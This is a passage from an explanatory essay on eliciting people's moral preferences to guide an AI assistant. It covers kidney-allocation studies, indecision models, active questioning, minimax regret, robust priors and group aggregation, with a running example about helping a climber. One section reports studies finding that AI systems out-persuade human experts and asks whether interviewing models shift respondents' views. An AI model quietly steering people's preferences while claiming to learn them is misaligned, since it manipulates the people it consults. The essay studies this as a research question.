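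Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the pairs that divided people, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People wavered most when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their own choices scored the two patients about equally. That finding is slightly circular, since the model was fitted partly to the choices on which they wavered.

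Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. For simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the figure was only 89%, so the small number of answers per session accounts for about half of the disagreement. Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less than models from two sessions with the same person. This comparison understates the difference, however, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and were less affected by chance.

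Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. The researchers avoided the circularity in the earlier study by measuring the difficulty of each repeated pair from people's answers to other pairs. They again found that people wavered more on close calls.

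They then divided participants at the median on two measures: how consistently each person answered the repeated pairs, and how similar the models fitted to successive sessions were. The 147 people who were more stable on both measures tended to rely on fewer facts as the study went on. The 153 who were less stable on both kept using many facts but changed how much weight they gave each one. When the researchers trained a model on one session from a person in this second group, its predictions became significantly less accurate over time in three of four tests. Random error at a constant rate would lower a model's accuracy but wouldn't make it decline over time. Unless people answered more carelessly as they tired, some of their preferences probably changed.

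We can't tell from people's choices alone whether a change in their preferences deserves respect. People who come to rely on fewer facts when answering questions about kidneys may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. To apply that rule, a designer needs to know people's reasons and make a normative judgment about which reasons count.

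Both studies asked members of the public about hypothetical patients, and many dropped out before the end. Neither study asked participants to judge an AI assistant's behaviour, so the percentages may not carry over to the climber.

### What "I can't decide" means

Designers often assume that undecided respondents would choose at random if forced. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with 15 questions about kidney patients. The researchers gave 62 people the option of answering that they would flip a coin, and required another 60 to choose a patient.

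| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |

When participants had to choose between two patients, the more popular one received 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin instead, that patient's share was 89% if the designer ignores the votes for a coin flip and 77% if she splits them equally between the patients. Neither method matches the 83% from the forced choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would rather flip a coin would have to pick the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose, a weaker preference than the 89% among people who were willing to decide.

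Even a trivial difference can produce this leaning. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would estimate a strong preference that most of these participants did not want to act on.

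In one of their models, people are undecided when the options seem too similar:

P(undecided) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^(U(A) − U(B)) + e^(U(B) − U(A)))

Here λ measures how readily the respondent declines to choose. If λ is 1, a respondent who rates two replies equally will be undecided 58% of the time, and one who rates them two units apart will be undecided 27% of the time. In other models, respondents are undecided because both replies are good or because both are bad. The designer can then learn from an "I can't decide" how good the respondent finds the replies overall, which a choice between two replies can never show.

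The researchers fitted these models to 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The version based on similarity fitted best for 29 of them, and the version based on both options being good for 22. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the assignments are rough, but no single explanation covered everyone.

A questionnaire can ask for the explanation directly. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested language models with answer options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". Without such an option, the models typically chose one patient with little hesitation. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on simulated respondents to identify questions that people can't decide.

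### Does active elicitation still help?

If people waver, a protocol that bases each question on earlier answers may choose its questions badly. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this with simulated respondents. In the basic set-up, each respondent scored patients using a fixed weighted sum of 3 to 15 features, then chose the patient with the higher score. The program asked between 5 and 50 questions. Its accuracy was the share of 1,000 new choices it predicted correctly, averaged over 50 respondents.

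The researchers compared three ways of choosing questions. The first picked pairs at random. The second, the *version-space* method, considered all the weights that fit the answers so far and tried to eliminate as many as possible. In practice, it drew 1,000 candidate pairs and picked the one whose two patients had the closest scores under its current estimate. The third used a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over possible scoring functions, to pick the candidate pair with the highest expected information gain. All three used the same type of linear model to make predictions, so any difference in accuracy came from the questions.

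Both active methods beat random questions in every case when respondents had stable preferences, answered without noise, and reasoned in a way the linear model could represent. The researchers then introduced preferences that changed during the interview, reasoning the model could not represent, and noise.

| Simulated respondent | Active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Switches to new weights, 5 features | Gaussian process ahead within 20 questions of the switch |
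| Switches to new weights, 10 features | Both similar or worse after the switch |
| Follows if-then rules, few features | Both similar or worse |
| Follows if-then rules, many features | Gaussian process slightly better |
| Lets a few features affect one another's weight | Both can be better |
| Uses many features hidden from the program | Little or no advantage |
| Makes random errors after scoring each pair | Gaussian process better even with heavy noise; version space better only with light noise |
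| Draws slightly different weights for each question | No advantage at almost any level of noise |

The size and timing of a change also mattered. In one version, the respondent dropped every feature except the one she cared about most. With 5 features and a change after 10 questions, the Gaussian process outperformed random questions again within 10 more. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method outperformed random questions for the rest of the interview, and they sometimes did worse. But if the respondent kept her four most important features, both methods recovered well.

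All three methods suffered from out-of-date answers because the program fitted its model to the whole interview. The active methods also used those answers to choose new questions, so they kept asking about preferences the respondent no longer held. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. These remedies would waste good data if the respondent had only been making random errors, so the designer needs some idea of whether the respondent's preferences actually changed.

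For Nadia, the most instructive result is the difference between two kinds of noise, which can make a respondent look equally inconsistent. Active elicitation still helped when respondents had a single set of weights but made random errors, because well-chosen questions find those weights sooner. It gained almost nothing when the weights themselves varied from question to question, because the program could then learn only their average.

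The simulated respondents were much simpler than people, and the questions never changed their weights. The simulations therefore do not cover preferences formed by the questions.

### Why informative questions can be unreliable

The version-space method selects pairs that the respondent will probably score almost equally. If she never wavers, her answer about such a pair eliminates about half of the remaining possibilities. But the kidney studies found that people waver most on close calls, so the method tends to choose the questions with the least reliable answers.

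The averages from the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues show how much this could matter. Suppose Nadia starts at 50% on which of two patients a respondent usually favours, then sees one answer. If people give their usual answer 99% of the time, she should be 99% sure. If the pair is difficult and people give their usual answer only 86% of the time, she should be 86% sure. A protocol that assumed 99% for every question would be wrong about 14% of the difficult pairs instead of the 1% it implies.

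Information gain partly avoids this, because it favours questions whose answers the designer can't predict but the respondent finds easy to give. There are plenty of these at the start of an interview. As the designer's estimate improves, the questions whose answers she still can't predict are increasingly ones the respondent finds hard to decide. The last answers in a long interview may well be the least reliable, and the information gain calculation will allow for this only if the response model has the right amount of noise near the boundary.

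### Can the interviewer change the answer?

Li and colleagues checked whether GATE, the protocol in which GPT-4 writes its own questions, influenced people's later judgments. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had only written a paragraph about their preferences. The shares were similar, and the researchers report no effect.

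This is reassuring about large shifts in one direction. But the check compared groups, so it would miss an interview that moved some people towards "yes" and as many others towards "no". The groups were also small, with 20 to 30 people for each method and task. Even if the designer combines the three GATE versions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points on a single question. And writing a paragraph may have shaped the comparison group's preferences too.

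Language models have since become much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

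The two results are compatible, because GPT-4 was used to learn what people thought and the later systems were used to change it. The persuasion experiments show that the lack of large effects in five-minute interviews with GPT-4 is weak evidence about a newer model that explains the issues as it asks about them, although they don't show that a neutral interviewer shifts opinions. A designer can reduce the risk of influencing respondents by keeping the model's questions short and giving everyone the same prewritten background information.

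Some influence may be welcome. GATE's users said that its questions raised considerations they had not thought of, and Li and colleagues count this as a benefit. But if a question about the rescuers leads a respondent to refuse the climber, we can't tell from her answer whether she discovered what she valued all along or the question made the rescuers seem more important than she would normally find them.

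### Is there a fixed target?

Many designers treat instability as error. They assume that the respondent has a stable preference and that each answer measures it imperfectly. Much of the evidence fits this view. People almost always repeated their answers to easy questions, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will waver on close ones. Averaging repeated answers also works well under this assumption. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her lapses are independent, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time.

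Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct preferences through interaction, and that asking about a preference influences how it forms. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read about its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. They also cite evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. They conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, because there is no fixed preference to satisfy.

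Wording effects are a serious problem for the view that instability is error, because they are systematic. Suppose 60% of people favour giving a climber help with a warning when the question mentions his chance of survival, and 45% do when it mentions his chance of death. If Nadia always uses the first wording, collecting more answers will only make her more certain of the 60% figure. She could use both wordings and report 52.5%, but that figure depends on her decision to use them equally often.

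The evidence for constructed preferences does not show that everything people value is equally changeable. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent. Someone may care about autonomy all her life and still be unsure what it implies for a climber without a rope. It is therefore reasonable to assume that people have fixed preferences on questions they find easy, but much less reasonable to assume this for the contested cases that a designer most needs to ask about.

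In an intermediate case, people have stable preferences but are still finding out what they are. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They assume a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss relative to always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, an observer who assumes that the learner's latest action is her favourite will do almost as well as the learner herself. But no method is guaranteed to recover her whole reward function. For example, someone who has settled on her favourite reply may reveal little about how she ranks the others.

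This is a reason for Nadia to give later answers more weight when she wants to know which reply a respondent likes best. But the learner in the theory experiences a reward after every action. A respondent who judges imaginary climbers never finds out how her choice turned out, so she may not be learning in the sense the proof requires.

### Designing an interview that can tell the difference

A designer doesn't have to decide in advance which view is right, because several inexpensive measures help under both.

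If instability is error, Nadia can measure it by repeating questions. If 200 respondents answer the same question twice and about a quarter of them change their answer, she will know the true rate of change to within about six percentage points. She should repeat difficult questions as well as easy ones, because the error rate on easy questions will be far lower than on difficult ones. She should also repeat some questions in a later session, because people may remember what they said ten minutes ago.

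If the questions shape preferences, Nadia needs to randomly vary their order, their wording and the position of the replies, so that no single version determines the result. She should record which version each person saw so that she can report differences between versions instead of averaging them away.

An "I can't decide" option is useful on either view. It keeps forced guesses out of the estimate and identifies people who may not have formed a preference yet. Asking people why they can't decide would separate those who find both replies acceptable from those who find neither acceptable or want to know more about the climber.

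Choosing some questions at random, perhaps 5 in an interview of 20, guards against the failures that Keswani and colleagues simulated. These questions do not depend on earlier answers, so they can reveal that a respondent's preferences have changed or that the model fits her badly. They also give critics some data that was not selected using the designer's prior. If the respondent's preferences are stable and the model is right, the random questions only make the interview slightly slower.

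None of these measures directly tests whether the choice of prior has shaped people's values. Nadia and Tom could test this by randomly assigning respondents to her protocol or his, then asking everyone the same final questions. They would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. If the groups gave different final answers, that would mean the questions each prior led to had changed what people said they valued. Neither designer could correct for this by reanalysing the transcripts.

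## Can a protocol work without agreement on a single prior?

Most of the protocols described so far start from one designer's prior, and a critic who rejects it has to recalculate afterwards with his own. A designer who expects a dispute can instead leave probabilities out and guard against the worst case, or keep all the disputed priors and choose questions that are useful under each. She can also keep asking questions until everyone would take the same action, even if their beliefs still differ.

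### Minimax regret

Boutilier, who helped develop the interview-planning methods described earlier, also worked on cases where nobody can put reliable probabilities on a person's utilities. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, define the rule he used. The program knows only that the person's utility function u lies somewhere in a feasible set U. The *regret* of a decision d is how far it falls short of the best decision available:

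R(d, u) = max over d′ of u(d′) − u(d)

Its *maximum regret* is the largest shortfall that any utility function in the set could produce:

MR(d, U) = max over u in U of R(d, u)

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the decision with the smallest maximum regret.

To apply the rule to the climber, suppose each reply gets a score from 0 to 10, depending on what the respondent values most.

| Reply | Score if autonomy comes first | Score if protection comes first | Maximum regret |
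|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Warn, then comply | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Warning wins because it is never more than 4 points below the best reply. The calculation uses no probabilities, so Nadia and Tom can both accept it without agreeing on how likely each hypothesis is.

The same rule can guide an interview. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) treats each answer as a constraint that removes some utility functions from the feasible set. Suppose respondents can also fall between the two extremes, placing a weight w from 0 to 1 on autonomy. Complying then scores 10w, warning 6 + 2w, and refusing 10 − 10w. Before any answers, warning has a maximum regret of 4, which occurs if w is 0 and refusing is best. The interviewer could therefore sensibly start by asking whether the respondent prefers help with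 a warning or a refusal.

If she prefers warned help, w must be above 1/3. The maximum regret of warned help falls to 2, and its strongest alternative is now plain help. If she also prefers warned help to plain help, w must be below 3/4, and the maximum regret falls to 0. The designer can stop after these two questions, although w could still be anywhere between 1/3 and 3/4. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) calls such an option *necessarily preferred*, meaning that it is at least as good as each alternative under every utility function that fits the answers. The program in that paper, which also uses regret to choose its questions, needed at most 25 questions to plan routes through 300 cities with seven competing objectives.

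A program that doesn't use probabilities doesn't model the chance that a respondent makes a mistake. If the respondent misreads the first question and picks refusal, the program will infer that w is below 1/3, calculate that refusal has no regret, and stop. If her true w is 1, the assistant will then give her the worst possible reply. Designers can allow a margin of error in each constraint. Benabbou and colleagues describe another program that discards the oldest answers when no utility function fits them all. But neither program will detect a mistaken answer that is consistent with the respondent's other answers.

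### What the worst case depends on

Caution can lead to worse results on average when the designer knows something about the respondents. Suppose a good survey finds that 95% of people put autonomy first. Complying would then score 9.5 on average and warning 7.9, but minimax regret still selects warning, because it gives the other 5% the same influence they would have as half the population.

The choice also depends on which replies are on the list. Suppose the assistant could alert the park rangers, who would stop the climb, and that this scores −10 if autonomy comes first and 20 if protection does. The maximum regret is now 20 for complying, 14 for warning, 10 for refusing and 20 for alerting the rangers. The minimax choice changes from warning to refusing, even though nobody has learned anything about the respondent and the rule doesn't select the new reply. A designer who gave each hypothesis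 50% would still choose warning, which has an expected score of 7, compared with 5 for each of the other replies. Anyone who can add replies to the list can therefore influence a minimax decision without changing the respondents' answers.

Regret, like averaging, requires utility functions with comparable scales. Braziunas and Boutilier follow the usual convention of giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. They can then place other outcomes on this scale by asking about gambles. For example, a designer could ask whether the respondent prefers guaranteed help with a warning to a gamble with a 70% chance of the best reply and a 30% chance of the worst. If she does, help with a warning has a utility of at least 0.7 for her.

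Such questions measure how strongly one person prefers some options to others. They do not show whether the gap between best and worst matters as much to someone who puts protection first as to someone who puts autonomy first. In the climber's case, warning remains the minimax choice if the designer multiplies the protection scores by anything between 0.2 and 2.5. Below that range the minimax choice is to comply, and above it to refuse. The choice to warn is therefore fairly robust to differences in scale, but if the scores were closer together, the scale could decide the result.

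### Learning the utilities themselves

Regret depends on the list of options, which is one reason to learn a person's utilities and not just find one reply with low regret. Suppose that after the two-question interview above, the company adds a reply in which the assistant asks the climber to speak to a guide first. This reply scores 5 if autonomy comes first and 9 if protection does, so it beats warned help whenever w is below 1/2. The designer knows only that w is between 1/3 and 3/4, so the maximum regret of warned help rises from 0 to 1, and she has to interview the respondent again.

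Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, faced this problem with the rules for allocating donor hearts in the United States. The available policies will change as patients, donor supply and clinical practice change, and a guarantee of low regret for one set of policies does not generally hold for another. They therefore aimed to estimate each person's utilities accurately enough to reuse them and combine them with other people's. They note that minimax regret could achieve this if the designer calculated it over every conceivable outcome, because it would then equal half the worst-case squared distance between the estimated and true weights. Estimating the weights to within 0.05, as they wanted, would require reducing regret to 0.00125.

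Their participants compared two results of a whole allocation system, whereas the kidney studies described earlier asked people to choose between patients. Each comparison covered six measures: years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and how far hearts travel. Participants could also answer that a pair was too close to call.

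The program has no prior. It begins with every set of six weights that are zero or more and add up to 1, and each answer rules out the weights that contradict it. To choose the next question, the program finds a central point in the remaining region and constructs two outcomes that those weights score about equally. The outcomes differ in the direction where the remaining weights are most spread out, so either answer should remove a large part of the region. This *cutting-plane* method is fast but can stall, so after 30 questions the program moves to a slower second phase that is guaranteed to finish if the answers contain no errors. In this phase, it asks the respondent to sort small samples from a list of candidate outcomes and discards those that her answers show cannot be her favourite.

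The 26 participants, from academic communities, needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. The researchers excluded people who gave up, which happened after about eight questions on average. For those who finished, the learned weights correctly predicted 76% of answers to ten further questions, or 91% when the researchers allowed errors of up to 0.1 in utility. In simulations with very noisy answers, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35, but that limit is seven times the target.

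The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. In a simulation of real patients and donors from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect knowledge of who would need a heart and when one would become available. Current US policy achieved 66%. But a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the finer details of what participants wanted. These figures are all based on the participants' averaged weights, so someone who thinks that patients or surgeons should set the weights could reject the results.

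The researchers used no prior, but they still made assumptions about values. They chose the six measures and assumed that utility is a weighted sum of them. They prove that without a restriction like this, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of measures. The weighted sum also predicted participants' answers better than language models that had read the participants' written explanations, although only 13 people wrote any. Critics who have no prior to dispute can still object to what the program is able to represent.

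### Questions that hold up under several priors

Designers who want to keep probabilities can work with a *set of priors*, several priors kept side by side because no single one is agreed. Go and Isaac, whose two blood tests supplied the earlier example with two questions, build the set around a reference prior P. It contains every prior Q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from P is no more than a chosen limit ε:

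Σ Q(v) ln(Q(v) / P(v)) ≤ ε

The *robust information gain* of a question is its lowest expected information gain under any prior in the set. The designer asks the question with the highest robust information gain. With a reference of 50% and a limit of 0.082 nats, the set runs from 30% to 70%, and the designer chooses question B over question A.

With two hypotheses, a designer only has to check the two ends of the range. With many, there are far too many priors to check, so Go and Isaac use an approximation. They continue to predict answers with the reference prior, and for each set of values v they calculate D(v), the divergence of the answers that such a respondent would give from the predicted ones. The average of D(v) under the reference prior is the ordinary expected information gain. The robust version gives more weight to the respondents about whom the question reveals least:

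robust gain ≈ max over λ > 0 of −λ [ε + ln Σ P(v) e^(−D(v)/λ)]

The program only has to search for the best value of one number, λ, and can reuse the D(v) values from the ordinary calculation. The result is at least the true worst case and exceeds it by at most ε.

The method cannot help a critic who thinks the reference prior, P, leaves out a hypothesis. If P gives a hypothesis no probability, any prior that gives it some is infinitely far from P, so no finite limit on distance is wide enough to include that prior in the set. Go and Isaac also assume that the response model is correct.

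Another difficulty arises when the disputed priors are far apart. If Priya's original 90% is the reference, the limit has to be 1.76 nats to include her critic's 10%. But certainty that the respondent puts autonomy first is only 0.11 nats from Priya's prior, so the set includes that too. Someone who is certain expects to learn nothing from any question, so every question has a robust information gain of zero and the rule ranks them all equally. Priya would do better to put only the two disputed priors in the set, since Question B has an expected information gain of 0.08 nats under either.

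### A game against nature

In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) allow for errors in the response model as well as the prior. They describe the problem as a game between a designer, who chooses how to pick questions, and an imaginary opponent called nature. Nature knows the designer's method and chooses the true distribution of values and answers to make the questions as uninformative as possible.

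If nature could choose anything, it would make people's answers unrelated to their values, and every question would be worthless. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore limit how far nature's distribution can diverge from the designer's model. They show that the best defence is to choose questions by a more cautious measure of information, and also to learn less from each answer than Bayes' rule would:

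P(values given answer) ∝ P(values) × P(answer given values)^α

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and α is between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and as α approaches 0, the answers' effect shrinks to nothing. Setting α to 0.5 halves each answer's effect on the log-odds, so a "yes" to question B multiplies the odds of autonomy by 2.1 instead of 4.43.

In one simulation, Abdulsamad and colleagues estimated two success rates with a model that understated how much results vary. The typical error fell from 0.106 under the standard method to 0.071 with the best α they tried. In another, they fitted a straight line to data with more extreme values than the model assumed, and the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. Both simulations tested mistakes in the assumed noise, so they support using the method to guard against a bad response model but provide little evidence about disputed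 priors. The researchers acknowledge that the method may be too conservative and that they do not know how to adjust α as data comes in.

### Stopping when everyone would act alike

A protocol can also leave the priors unreconciled and compare only the replies they lead to. If p is the probability that the respondent puts autonomy first, the expected scores are 10p for complying, 6 + 2p for warning and 10 − 10p for refusing. Warning has the highest expected score whenever p is between 1/3 and 3/4. If Tom puts p at 40% and Nadia puts it at 70%, both would warn the climber and then help, so they can choose a reply without settling their dispute.

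Now suppose Priya has moderated her view to 80% and her critic has moved to 20%. She would comply and he would refuse. They ask question B and others like it, which 18.4% of people in each group answer against their own view. The table shows what each would do, depending on how far "yes" is ahead of "no".

| "Yes" minus "no" | Critic: probability of autonomy | Critic's reply | Priya: probability of autonomy | Priya's reply |
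|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | refuse | 17% | refuse |
| −1 | 5% | refuse | 47% | warn |
| 0 | 20% | refuse | 80% | comply |
| +1 | 53% | warn | 95% | comply |
| +2 | 83% | comply | 99% | comply |

They agree on the reply once there is a lead of two in either direction, which takes 2.9 answers on average. Their beliefs may still be 16 percentage points apart, but neither has to persuade the other. Anyone whose prior lies between theirs would also accept the reply.

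Priya and her critic will never both recommend a warning, however many questions they ask, because their log-odds always stay 2.77 apart and the range in which a warning is best is only 1.79 wide. A warning is still a reasonable fallback if they run out of time before they agree. At the start, Priya rates it 0.4 points below her preferred reply and the critic rates it 1.6 points below theirs, while each rates the other's choice 6 points below their own.

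The lead of two will point the wrong way for 4.8% of respondents, and the assistant will then give them the reply that suits them least. A designer can reduce this error rate by requiring a larger lead, but she cannot work out how large it should be from the agreement between two people.

Further questions can still be useful when people already agree on the reply. Tom and Nadia agree on it before asking anything, but Tom expects one answer to question B to improve the final score by 1.4 points, and Nadia expects 0.8. A better rule is to stop only when the same reply is best under every prior and the next question is not worth its burden under any of them. The designer still needs a response model that everyone accepts.

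### Who decides which priors count?

Each of these methods replaces an argument about one prior with an argument about which priors belong in the set. A wider set is more inclusive but makes agreement slower. With priors from 20% to 80%, the interview ends at a lead of two. With priors from 2% to 98%, it ends at a lead of four, which takes about 6 answers, and with priors from 0.1% to 99.9%, it ends at a lead of six, which takes about 9. If the set includes a prior that gives autonomy zero probability, the recommendation under that prior will always be to refuse, so the protocol can never reach agreement on helping the climber.

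This gives people with extreme views a veto and an incentive to exaggerate. If the assistant refuses until the designers agree, anyone who wants it to refuse can submit a prior close to zero and prolong the interview. A designer could limit the set to priors that someone can support with evidence. She could also set a maximum number of questions and choose the fallback in advance, although people who favour different replies will disagree about the fallback too. Conversely, a designer who wants a quick result can leave out the critics' priors and report that everyone included agrees.

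The dispute over which priors to include in the set is partly a factual one about which priors are plausible. Whether a person should have a say in the set even if her prior is implausible is a normative question, and calculating information gain cannot settle it.

### A prior over priors

Some designers would avoid choosing between the priors by assigning each one a probability. Suppose a moderator thinks Priya and her critic are equally likely to be right. For a single respondent, the moderator's probability of autonomy is the average of 80% and 20%, which is 50%. This pools the two priors into one, and anyone can dispute the weights as easily as the original figures. A prior over those weights would also average out to a single prior.

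The extra level is more useful when the dispute is about a population and the designer interviews several people. Suppose Priya believes that 80% of the public put autonomy first and her critic believes that 20% do. If interviews show that 7 of the first 10 respondents put autonomy first, the odds in Priya's favour rise 256-fold. Even a moderator who had given her view a probability of 1% would now give it 72%. The answers can therefore correct a bad choice of weights, as long as no weight is zero. But if the true share were 50%, both views would be equally wrong, and the moderator's confidence would swing between them by chance. Spreading the probability over every possible share, as the hierarchical models described earlier do, would be safer.

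Worst-case methods also face a version of the regress. Go and Isaac concede that doubting a prior "seems recursive", and someone still has to choose the limit ε. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe α as a subjective choice, much like the choice of prior. Adding another level to justify either number would raise the same question about the new level.

In practice, the regress can stop once the remaining disagreement no longer affects the reply. The moderator will recommend a warning as long as the weight on Priya's view is between 22% and 92%. Two moderators who gave it 30% and 85% would therefore both recommend a warning, even though Priya and her critic recommend different replies. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, since moderators at 10% and 95% would disagree about the reply.

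A designer can sometimes avoid choosing a set by publishing the range of priors for which her recommendation holds. For the climber, she would report that warning is best for any probability of autonomy between 33% and 75%. Tom can then see that his 40% falls inside the range, and Priya that her 80% falls just outside it. The range is easy to report here because there are only two hypotheses. With six weights, as in the heart study, it would be a region in several dimensions, and critics would probably need a program to check whether their priors were inside it. Critics would also have to accept the scores, the list of replies and the response model the designer used to calculate the range.

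## Can parties with different priors agree on one protocol?

So far, the people disputing a prior have agreed about how good each reply would be for each kind of respondent. In practice, they may also want different things. Suppose two factions in a company must agree on one protocol for consulting the public and one assistant that acts on the results. One faction wants the assistant to respect the climber's autonomy, the other wants it to protect him, and each believes that most of the public is on its side.

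### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi studied group decisions of this kind in 1955, for groups that agree about the probabilities. He assumed that each member maximises expected utility, and that whoever decides for the group does too. He also assumed the *Pareto principle*: if every member considers one option at least as good as another, so does the group. It follows that the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

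U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Suppose the factions' utilities are the scores used earlier. For complying, warning and refusing, the autonomy faction's scores are 10, 8 and 0, and the protection faction's are 0, 6 and 10. The weights now replace the probabilities, so warning is best whenever the autonomy faction has between a third and three-quarters of the weight. Harsanyi left open how to choose the weights, as Brandl (2020) notes in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*.

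The theorem fails when members have different beliefs. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, credits this discovery to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995). They showed that a group which follows the Pareto principle and maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities must then adopt one member's preferences. Brandl gives the two exceptions, when all members share the same beliefs or all share the same utility function.

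The conflict shows up in choices that matter to only one faction. Suppose each faction thinks it 80% likely that most of the public agrees with it. The company considers a gamble that would give the autonomy faction 1 unit if the public favours autonomy and take away 2 units otherwise. The autonomy faction expects to gain 0.4 units and the protection faction doesn't care, so the Pareto principle requires the company to accept. But if the company gives the autonomy faction any weight, it can accept only if its own probability that the public favours autonomy is at least two-thirds. Likewise, it can accept a mirror-image gamble for the protection faction only if that probability is at most one-third. The company can satisfy both requirements only by giving one faction no weight, which makes it indifferent to that faction's gambles. Suitably chosen gambles would produce the same contradiction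 even if the factions put the probability that the public favours autonomy at 51% and 49%.

### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2016, written in 1997) argued that the Pareto principle is too strong in these cases because people can agree for incompatible reasons. He called this *spurious unanimity*. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2001) illustrates it with two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning. If winning is worth 1 unit, losing −5 and not fighting 0, each expects to gain at least 0.1 units. Both prefer the duel, so the Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too, although at least one of them must be badly wrong about his chances.

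The two factions could make the same mistake. Suppose they can put the climber question to an all-or-nothing public vote or accept a compromise. For each faction, winning the vote is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and the compromise is worth 0.6. Each thinks the public is 80% likely to side with it, so each values the vote at 0.8 and prefers it to the compromise.

The autonomy and protection factions each prefer the vote only if their own chance of winning exceeds 60%, so no shared forecast would make both prefer it. If each faction's chance is between 40% and 60%, both prefer the compromise. The vote also always produces one winner and one loser, for a total utility of 1, while the compromise gives 1.2. If the company weighs the factions equally, it should therefore reject the vote without forecasting the result.

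### When should a group respect unanimity?

Gilboa and colleagues propose that society must respect a unanimous preference only when people hold identical beliefs about what the choice depends on. For example, if the factions agree that 10% of respondents will misread a certain question, the company should respect any preference they share about a choice that depends only on that figure. It need not respect their shared preference for the vote. Under this weaker principle, the group's utilities are again a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs.

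Brandl adds further conditions, including that the rule treats everyone alike and that nobody can impose a belief on the group. These conditions lead to a specific rule that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and takes a plain average of everyone's beliefs. For the factions, the average forecast is 50% and the rule selects the compromise. The rescaling again assumes that different people's utilities are comparable.

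The condition proposed in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) covers more cases. It requires that there be some belief that would lead everybody to the same preference if they all held it. If the compromise were worth only 0.45, the factions would pass this test, because both would prefer the vote under any shared forecast between 45% and 55%. Their actual forecasts would still differ, so the condition based on identical beliefs would not apply. The argument for this test is that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes can't. People who want different things can both gain from a trade, but if they trade only because their expectations differ, one of them may simply be wrong.

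People with identical beliefs can agree only because each lacks information that another has. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem, which Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance". Suppose both factions start out 50% confident that a respondent puts autonomy first. Each privately hears a different answer that favours that hypothesis 4 to 1, so both move to 80%. If the answers are independent, together they favour it 16 to 1, and both factions would be at 94% if they knew both answers. They might therefore agree on a reply that is best at 80% but not at 94%. The factions can avoid this by sharing their transcripts before the company looks for agreement.

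### What if each party has a range of beliefs?

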